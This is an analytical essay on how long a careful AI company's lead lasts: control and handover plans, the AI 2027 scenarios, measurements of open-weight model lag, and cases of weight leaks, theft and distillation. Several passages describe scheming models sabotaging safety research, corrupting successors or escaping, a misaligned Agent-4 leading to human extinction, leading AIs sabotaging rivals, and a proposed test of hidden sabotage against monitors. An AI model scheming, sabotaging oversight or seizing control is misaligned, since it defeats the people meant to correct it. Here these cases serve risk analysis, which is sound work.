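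Under this plan, the company would keep making its models more capable until they could run AI development and safety research themselves if they were trustworthy. It would then stop increasing their general abilities and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy and better at safety work, before handing over to them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues for handing over because control stops working once AI systems are capable enough, and because a company that keeps people in charge of more and more decisions becomes less competitive. The company shouldn't use up its whole lead before the handover, because the AIs will also need time to be careful.

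Greenblatt and Larsen argue for waiting this long before slowing down because better models do more safety research in each month of the pause and are also better subjects to study. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company can pause for at most six months. If its models make safety research three times as fast as people could manage alone, pausing now gives it 18 months' worth of research. If slightly better models made the work ten times as fast, pausing a little later would give it five years' worth.

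Control might fail before the models reach the planned stopping point. Greenblatt and Larsen expect it to last that long but aren't certain. If it doesn't, the company could stop at the last model it can control. They think it would usually do better to continue, accepting some risk of losing control early so that it has more time later to make the handover safe. With the same invented numbers, continuing would be worthwhile if it added two percentage points of risk and the extra research removed ten.

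The trade looks worse if the models are scheming. The company can't trust research from a model it can no longer control, so the extra three and a half years' worth of work might be sabotaged. Greenblatt and Larsen rank this kind of sabotage second among the threats to guard against, behind models secretly corrupting their successors. They rank escape fourth, behind AIs gaining political influence, because so much computing power is inside the leading company.

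They even consider dropping control early in a desperate situation. The company would gamble that its models aren't scheming and put the time and money it saved into preparing the handover. So in a plan with only a few months, control competes for time and money with the alignment work it is supposed to make possible.

### How a larger lead changes the advice

A company with a large lead could pause before the planned stopping point, while its models were still easy to control, and have enough time to pause again later. Greenblatt and Larsen think such a lead is unlikely under Plan C. More generally, a company has reason to pause for longer if it sees signs of scheming and for less time if competitors are close.

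Poor security can reverse the usual advice. If American companies coordinate well but can't protect their weights, and Chinese companies progress mainly by using what leaks, then slowing down early gives up almost none of the American lead, because the Chinese companies slow down too. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the American companies might then move only as fast as China would by itself. This would gain them time overall but help much less with containment, because each new model would soon be running in China as well, under whatever restrictions its new owners chose.

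In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) uses a broader version of Plan C, in which several careful companies pause together for as long as they are jointly ahead of the nearest company that won't. The lead might be six months for one company or two months for a pair. He argues against the view that a careful company should stop and raise awareness whatever its rivals do. He thinks a global pause would be much better, but that if companies can't get one, they should be ready to use a short lead well. Greenblatt and Larsen mention that a company could stop, let others overtake it, and give them whatever safety methods it develops. They doubt that chief executives would allow this, and rivals might not use the methods.

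Plan C gives a company time to build one trustworthy system, but the handover doesn't remove the danger from other people's models either. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the AIs in charge to share their alignment method if it is easy enough for rivals to adopt. If it isn't, a rival in a hurry won't use it and will probably end up with a rogue AI. The leading AIs would then have to outpace the rivals, get them regulated, or sabotage them.

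Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, objects to the handover itself. He thinks most AI companies know people don't want one and have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, a short lead is worth less than Plan C assumes, because it helps developers do a better job of a handover they shouldn't attempt.

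### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* describes an early theft of model weights. The leading company, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal.

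In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 could triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods by January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but not whether it would want to. China steals Agent-2 in February, and OpenBrain's restrictions don't apply to the copies there.

The theft's effect on caution is clearest in October 2027, when OpenBrain's staff have evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is misaligned. They could stop using it, but DeepCent is now only about two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to models that are easier to supervise.

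In AI 2027, the theft makes caution harder but doesn't rule it out, since the cautious ending and the bad one both follow the same theft. It is hard to say how much the theft contributes to the bad ending, because DeepCent was already a serious rival and no version of the story has OpenBrain keep its weights secure and face the same decision. AI 2027 puts the chance that China would also steal the later models at about even.

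The scenario's assumption about security has held up well. In it, OpenBrain reaches the third of five levels on the research institute RAND's security scale by mid-2026, enough to stop criminal gangs but not states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies were at or just below that level in December 2026.

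*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story from the same group, the AI Futures Project, puts OpenBrain only about a month ahead of its American rivals. China is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. A company with a one-month lead couldn't pause for long even if its security were perfect.

### What the scenario leaves out

Andrew Dickson complained that *AI 2027* and similar scenarios have almost no place for open-weight models. In *AI 2027*, an open-weight model catches up with one of OpenBrain's older models in early 2026, so Dickson was not quite right to write that the scenario doesn't mention them at all. But open models have no real part in the later events, and Kokotajlo admitted that the writers hadn't discussed them much.

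Dickson's best example comes from the slowdown ending, in which tests in February 2028 show that a new OpenBrain model can plan the creation of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life), which could probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone could get the same plans by February 2029. Dickson also thought North Korea, Iran or Russia might use a year-old open model in ways that matter, even though none of them could train a leading model.

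He claims that a slowdown could lower the risk inside the labs but raise the risk from open models, because the world would wait longer for strong defensive AI. This argument applies mainly to dangers that need less capable AI, such as help with biological weapons. It is a good objection to a slowdown by one company or country, but it is weaker if open developers progress mainly by copying the leaders, since they would then slow down too. Even so, a slowdown does nothing about models already public, and a longer wait gives more people time to misuse them.

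Kokotajlo replied that an army of superintelligences would find terrorists and limit the damage. He also expected no engineered pandemic from 2025 to 2027, because open models wouldn't be good enough to do everything themselves and few groups want to cause one. He said he would be much more worried if someone showed him, for example, ten groups that wanted to make a pandemic virus and lacked only the expertise. That is a fair test, but such groups have strong reasons to hide, and a single group could be enough to cause a pandemic.

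Kokotajlo also defended the idea that a model a year behind would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, though he said this depends on how fast progress becomes. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who works at METR, similarly argues that a small lead can quickly become overwhelming if progress accelerates sharply enough. But this argument is a weaker answer to Dickson's point about slowdowns, because a year's lag means a smaller gap in ability when the leaders are deliberately going slowly.

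Kokotajlo said the scenario never shows OpenBrain attacking the people running dangerous open models because the writers had very little space. He thought that in the race ending, OpenBrain would realistically strike first at any terrorists or rival companies that posed a real threat, though probably none would pose one. He invited Dickson to write a short alternative scenario.

Scott Alexander, another of the writers, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that open models might stop mattering because governments will restrict them once AI masters hacking, unless someone can guarantee that nobody can train them to hack. Some rules may then be in place before AI masters biological weapons. The scenario leaves open whether a less capable model might give an early bioterrorist a small boost. The argument depends on AI mastering hacking before biological weapons, and on how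 capable the models already in circulation are when the restrictions begin.

### A plan without a leader

*AI 2040* deals with rivals by giving up the lead. AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid the race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers publish all AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Comparable models therefore spread on purpose, but to companies that outsiders can inspect.

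That would largely answer Dickson's objection to slowdowns if the limits also covered developers of open models. Publishing research has a drawback, though, because people could use new training methods to improve old open weights. The agreement would have to stop anyone from doing this on a large scale, and smaller efforts would be difficult to prevent.

The agreement could also collapse. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes a warning that a race after a failed deal would be much faster and more dangerous than a race without any deal, though the reviewer doubts that speed is such a large part of the risk. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposed safeguard that would let each side destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began, for instance with kill switches, if the deal breaks down. Control inside each lab would still matter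 after a collapse, because every company would have models near the frontier and a sudden reason to hurry.

### How many months, and over whom

The plans and scenarios differ in how much time they allow and in who else has, or soon gets, a comparable model:

| Plan or scenario | Time or lead assumed | Other holders of comparable models |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan A | About ten years | Developers in other countries, under an agreement |
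| Greenblatt, Plan B | One to three years | Foreign rivals, when the lead runs out |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | Two to nine months | The next company, when the lead runs out |
| Greenblatt, Plans D and E | Little or none | Competitors at about the same level |
| Alignment roadmap for Plan C | One to twelve months | Trailing American or foreign companies |
| Alexander | Two or six months, as examples | Other careful companies, which pause too |
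| *AI 2027* | Three to nine months over competitors, and about two over China by October 2027 | China, which steals Agent-2 |
| AI Futures Project, later scenario | About one month over American rivals, and over six over China until the theft | American rivals almost at once, then China |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | No lasting lead, but a ten-year delay | Dozens of companies around the world |

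The plans and scenarios differ partly because their writers have different rivals in mind. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that depend on America's lead over China, and says Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. But a long national lead gives a careful American company little time if another American company is a month behind and won't slow down. Plan C depends on the company's lead over the nearest developer who won't stop. If that developer publishes its weights, the company's lead ends on the same day everyone else can download a comparable model.

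## Measurements of how far open-weight models lag

The plans and scenarios assume leads of one month to three years. The lead that matters most in them is between one company's unreleased models and its closest rival's, which outsiders can't see. But several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the closed models sold to the public, and their estimates range from about two to ten months.

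Researchers measure the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score as well on the same test. For instance, DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, had been the first to reach. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, counts this as a lag of 4.3 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets the same result, 130 days, from a different index.

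This method measures how old an ability is when open-weight models reach it, but a lab with a dangerous new model needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match it. Nobody can observe that in advance, so people forecast it from past lags. The forecast will be wrong if progress in either closed or open-weight models speeds up or slows down.

### General ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to compare open and closed models going back to January 2023, and found that open models reached a given score 3.5 months after closed models on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

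Epoch AI measured the lag for each day of the first five months of 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The rule for "significantly better" favours the open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required it to have the higher score on the index itself, the lag grew from four months to six. The gap in points also suggests that four months is a little low, because Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

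Epoch changed its method between the two studies, and four months is well within the earlier estimate's range of error, so the one-month difference does not show that open models fell further behind.

Raschka's figures are more recent and use an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on that index. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. If a new open leader appeared every three months, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would average about 109 days, or a little over three and a half months, which is close to Epoch's figure.

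The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, and 177 days behind on 3 December. If the United States banned its own companies from releasing weights, the overall lag wouldn't change, because a Chinese model has a shorter lag.

The lag also depends on the user's hardware, because the largest open models need expensive servers. An August 2025 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. A hobbyist with a gaming computer may therefore have to wait several months longer for the same capabilities than a criminal group that rents servers.

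### Computer security

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities for the British government. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a comparison from mid-2026, when the leading open-weight candidates were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. Eighteen tasks were within reach of someone with technical training but little security experience, 25 needed an apprentice's skills, 19 a practitioner's and eight an expert's.

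At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind. In similar tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, compared with five months on the short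 tasks.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company, since nobody responds to the attack and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

Price partly offsets the lag. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can try many targets, or the same target many times, might well prefer a cheap model that is a few months behind. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

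AISI warned that the lag of four to seven months it had found might not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and no open-weight model in the comparison had matched them. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

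In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models in October 2026 on a version of Epoch's index restricted to computer security. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (from March), 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points doesn't mean much.

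Barry's estimate of six to seven months is closer to AISI's finding than it looks, because Barry counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) praised its coding. Counted from August, the lag would have been between four and five months.

Anthropic looked at cyber ability alone instead of an average. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. In late September, five months after Mythos Preview, they announced that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but Epoch's scores also put GLM-5.3 only slightly below Mythos Preview. A lab worried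 about a specific ability should probably plan for a window of four or five months, because a model can be good enough for a particular kind of harm without matching the best model overall.

### Why the figures disagree

| Measurement | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
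| AISI, mid-2026 | 70 short security tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Nearly 7 months for the better open model |
| Barry, October 2026 | Security benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |

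The LessWrong study, whose data run to about spring 2026, gives the clearest reason the estimates differ. It uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. Nine of these have public questions, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by failing to filter them out of its data. The testers keep the other eight wholly or partly private. The lag was nearly twice as long on the private benchmarks as on the public ones.

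Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks their developers may put more effort into improving public scores. The LessWrong writers suspect that the lag is even longer in ordinary work, because every developer trains on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, while the big closed labs also see what goes wrong when their many business customers use the models. They call this speculation, but it gets a little support from an Epoch exercise in which researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open ones struggled even with those.

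Distillation could have a similar effect. A model trained on a better model's answers should resemble it most on the kinds of questions its developer collected answers to, and less on unusual ones. A benchmark of familiar questions would then make the trained model look closer to the better one than it is. None of these studies measured the size of this effect.

Part of the difference comes from how the LessWrong study measures lag, not from cheating. The study divides each benchmark into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold to when an open model does. An open model that improves by a large amount passes several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. In the discussion of the study, a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could appear as ten months behind when it was clearly closer.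 The answer was that Kimi had closed a gap that had been open for ten months, which isn't the same as being ten months behind.

Lag in time is the better measure of the preparation window. If a danger begins at a certain level of ability, defenders have from the day a closed model reaches that level until the day an open one does. Open models improve in steps, and that level could fall anywhere between two steps, so the window will often be longer than the lag measured on the day an open model is released.

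The true lead is also longer than any of these figures, because the closed labs have unreleased models and Epoch and Raschka count only what the public can use. But open developers have unreleased models too. AISI had to wait to test Kimi K3 because Moonshot announced the model before releasing its weights. Moonshot could presumably run it without restrictions well before anyone else could download it, so a rival company trails the closed labs by less than the public does.

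Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from leaking, and those companies' versions sometimes have bugs. OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics benchmarks and has access to most of its problems, which could have raised its scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. In the LessWrong analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 decided which data points were good enough to use, though the writers overruled it in places, always to include more data.

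Choosing a different set of tests can change the history too. By Epoch's index, Llama 3.1-405B had caught up completely in 2024, while Raschka has it 71 days behind. Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that no single set of benchmarks can compare models across several years, because each benchmark belongs to the period in which somebody designed it. When a test is new, hardly any model can do it, and a few years later they all can, so it is informative only for a while in between. The best score on Epoch's test of understanding furniture assembly went from 28% to 80% in ten months. (Open models were about seven months behind on that one.)

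This makes it hard to tell whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed in computer security. The LessWrong study found that the general lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Raschka's release-day figures fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Four to seven months is a fair summary for computer security. For general ability, the evidence supports only a rough range of three to ten months, and the upper half seems more likely for work that doesn't resemble a benchmark.

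### What a few months are worth

A lag in months doesn't measure how much less an open model can do. METR measures ability by time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It bases task length on estimates of how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

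Suppose that open models follow the same curve some months later. With a lag of *L* months, the best open model could then handle tasks of

27 × 2^(−*L*/3.6) hours.

| Lag | Task length for the best closed model | Task length for the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 27 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 27 hours | 12 hours |
| 7 months | 27 hours | 7 hours |
| 10 months | 27 hours | 4 hours |

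These are illustrations rather than test results, and they assume that the doubling time was steady over the period and that a lag measured on other benchmarks also applies to long tasks. The second assumption is doubtful because in AISI's tests the lag was longer on long attacks than on short tasks.

If the lag stays at four months, open models will always manage a bit less than half the task length of closed ones, but the difference in hours will keep growing. After another 3.6 months, closed models would reach 54 hours and open ones 25. The ratio is the relevant measure for a contest between AIs, while the risk of a particular crime that takes an expert 20 hours depends on the date when open models can manage it, which a four-month lag postpones by four months however far ahead closed models are by then.

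There are a few direct measurements of open models. A reader of the LessWrong study pointed out that METR's last test of a Chinese model under its older method, in November 2025, gave Kimi K2 a task length of 58 minutes. That was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, which puts the lag at about nine months. This is a single old result, but it agrees with the longer lags on private tests. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases entirely.

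*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies the same idea to hacking. It puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5 could handle attacks about half as long as theirs. These lengths depend heavily on how much computation a model gets. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete attacks that take an expert about three hours, or ten and a half hours when the researchers gave it more computation on the tasks it had failed. An attacker could make up some of an open model's disadvantage by paying for more computation.

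### What could change the lag

Nearly all of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The LessWrong analysis gives almost the same results since July 2024 when it includes only Chinese models. The future lag therefore depends heavily on what Chinese companies can build, and they are short of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

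For example, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch estimates in a separate report that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips do less work for the same energy.

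A sevenfold national disadvantage should produce a longer lag than people have measured. It would take about 21 months to make up at the threefold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, and still nearly six months at sixtyfold, the top of the range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

One explanation is that the number of chips in a country is a poor guide to the size of its best training runs. According to Epoch's data, training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, while Anthropic says most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶. The computing power in a Chinese company's final training run may therefore be within a factor of ten of that used for a model that was the best in the world when it came out. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, which make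 better use of a given amount of computing power, and a smaller part to larger runs.

That would make a shortage of chips less decisive, but chips would still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. A company with few chips can keep up as long as it learns from others what worked, so the shortage would lengthen the lag most if the leaders also became better at keeping secrets.

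The shortage may also make borrowed ideas less useful, because some save more computing power in larger training runs. One example is the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an extrapolation that the transformer cut the computing power needed about 91-fold at the size its inventors trained in 2017, far more than in small experiments.

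AI might lengthen the lag by speeding up research in the labs that have the best models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this so far. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that AI abilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

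The evidence for this is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret much of it.

If the leader alone had sped up, the lag would already be much longer. Suppose a follower was four months behind in October 2025 and kept its old pace while the leader doubled its own. A year later, the follower would have made 12 months of progress at the old rate. The first four months of that progress would bring it to where the leader started, and the other eight would match what the leader did in its first four months at the new pace. The follower would then be eight months behind. Neither Raschka's figure of two to three months in late 2026 nor the four to five months for GLM-5.3 in computer security fits this. Either the followers have sped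 up by about as much, perhaps because they use AI in their own research and copy leaders that now move faster, or their scores exaggerate how well they are keeping up. The private benchmarks, where the lag was longest, could help decide between these explanations if somebody ran them on the open models of late 2026.

### The lags that nobody has measured

All of these studies measured how well models do what people ask. Lab-level control is meant for models that do something they weren't asked to do, and none of the studies measured how far open-weight models lag in scheming, sabotage or surviving without human help. AISI says its results cover only computer security and do not support conclusions about other abilities.

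Researchers could measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in sabotage. They could give a series of both the same programming tasks, instruct each model to hide a flaw in its work, and record how often a fixed monitor missed it. They could then find the first closed model that did as well as the latest open one. The time between the two releases would indicate how soon a careless operator could be running a model whose sabotage ordinary oversight can't catch. A model could do badly on purpose to hide its ability, but this is also a problem when evaluating closed models.

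The idea of a lag makes less sense for scheming than for hacking skill. Hacking skill tends to increase with general ability, so an open model that is a few months behind in general ability will probably be a few months behind in hacking too. Whether a model has hidden aims depends on how its developer trained it. An open model could be the first to scheme despite being less capable than every closed model, or it could match the best closed model and not scheme at all. An open model distilled from a schemer might pick up some or none of the schemer's aims along with its abilities.

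The lag has been only partly measured for the abilities a model would need to survive outside a lab. Rough estimates exist for hacking and for carrying out long tasks, but the model would also have to obtain money and machines and keep running while people tried to shut it down. If benchmarks don't cover the hardest of these steps, open models could be anywhere from a few weeks to several years behind on it, and a lab that relied on the usual estimate of four months would be guessing.

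## Cases of weights and abilities leaving companies

People outside the leading labs have usually waited a few months for a comparable model. How the model reaches them also matters, because a lab can block only some of the routes. People with early access have leaked weights, prosecutors have charged an insider with stealing secrets, and rivals have allegedly trained their models on answers from the leading labs' models. Developers have published the weights themselves far more often than any of these things have happened.

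### Leaks

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, Meta's first language model of that name. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted the files as a torrent on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Dickson mistakenly names the leaked model as Llama 2 in an essay on loss of control in open models, but Meta published Llama 2 itself in July 2023.

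Ten days after LLaMA leaked, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a chatbot they had made for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Meta's licence allowed academic work like this, but the method worked just as well for anyone who had the leaked weights. The leak didn't end anyone's lead, though, because OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, eleven days after the leak.

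Something similar happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with people outside the company. A lab that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids this kind of leak, so the two cases are poor evidence about how likely a closed model is to leak in 2026. One of the lab's employees could still publish the weights out of anger or conviction, but the same defences apply to that as to theft.

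### Theft and intrusion

RAND's security scale comes from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes 38 ways to attack a developer and sorts defences by the kind of attacker they would probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers |
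| 5 | Top-priority operations by the best state hackers |

RAND described its strongest attacker as a team of up to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. It thought companies would need years of work and government help to withstand such a team. Security reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, so Braun's premise about state attackers was still true two years after he stated it.

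Larger weight files take longer to steal, which gives a company more time to notice the theft. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, one of the new measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The weights of K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A thief who could take only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm would need 18 days to copy them.

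Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights up to December 2025, and the best-known security incidents of 2026 don't include one either. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The company may never notice the theft, and if it does, it has good reasons to keep quiet.

Thieves sometimes steal AI secrets other than model weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI datacentres. They could help a rival train its own models sooner, but wouldn't give it Google's models.

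In a similar case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, TechSpot reported. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have recorded plans and research ideas, which would help a rival build a comparable model sooner but would not give it one. An insider would also have gone undetected by other staff for a while, and RAND's third level is supposed to protect against insiders.

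Also in October, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. The intrusion fortunately stopped short of the weights, but nobody has reported that the agents tried to reach them, so it isn't much of a test of how well Anthropic guards them. It is more worrying that AI agents did the work in half a day, because cheap agents let less skilled attackers attempt what used to require a professional team.

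Outsiders may also get to use a restricted model without getting its weights. The trade magazine Security Management reported that in April 2026 Anthropic investigated claims that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, a model it was offering to only a few customers because of its hacking ability. This is a much smaller loss than theft of the weights, because every request an intruder makes still goes through Anthropic's servers, where the company can monitor the intruder and cut off access.

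### Distillation

In 2026, American developers complained much more about distillation than about theft. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, repeated the charge in an April memo.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of collecting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude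 Fable 5, and that Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, but SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence that it was in charge.

China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected such claims in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said that the Americans had no evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain their quality, and that some were already among the best in the world. According to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, after the September advisory the ministry called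 distillation common practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext.

The ministry's point about timing is fair, but it doesn't clear the companies. A model released shortly before K3 could hardly have supplied much of the text for K3's pretraining, but it could have supplied examples for post-training, which comes at the end. The agencies say that Moonshot was after this kind of material, mainly for programming and mathematics. The denials are also rather general. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Beijing didn't answer the allegations against any particular company. Some distillation therefore very probably happened, and the main uncertainty is how much it contributed.

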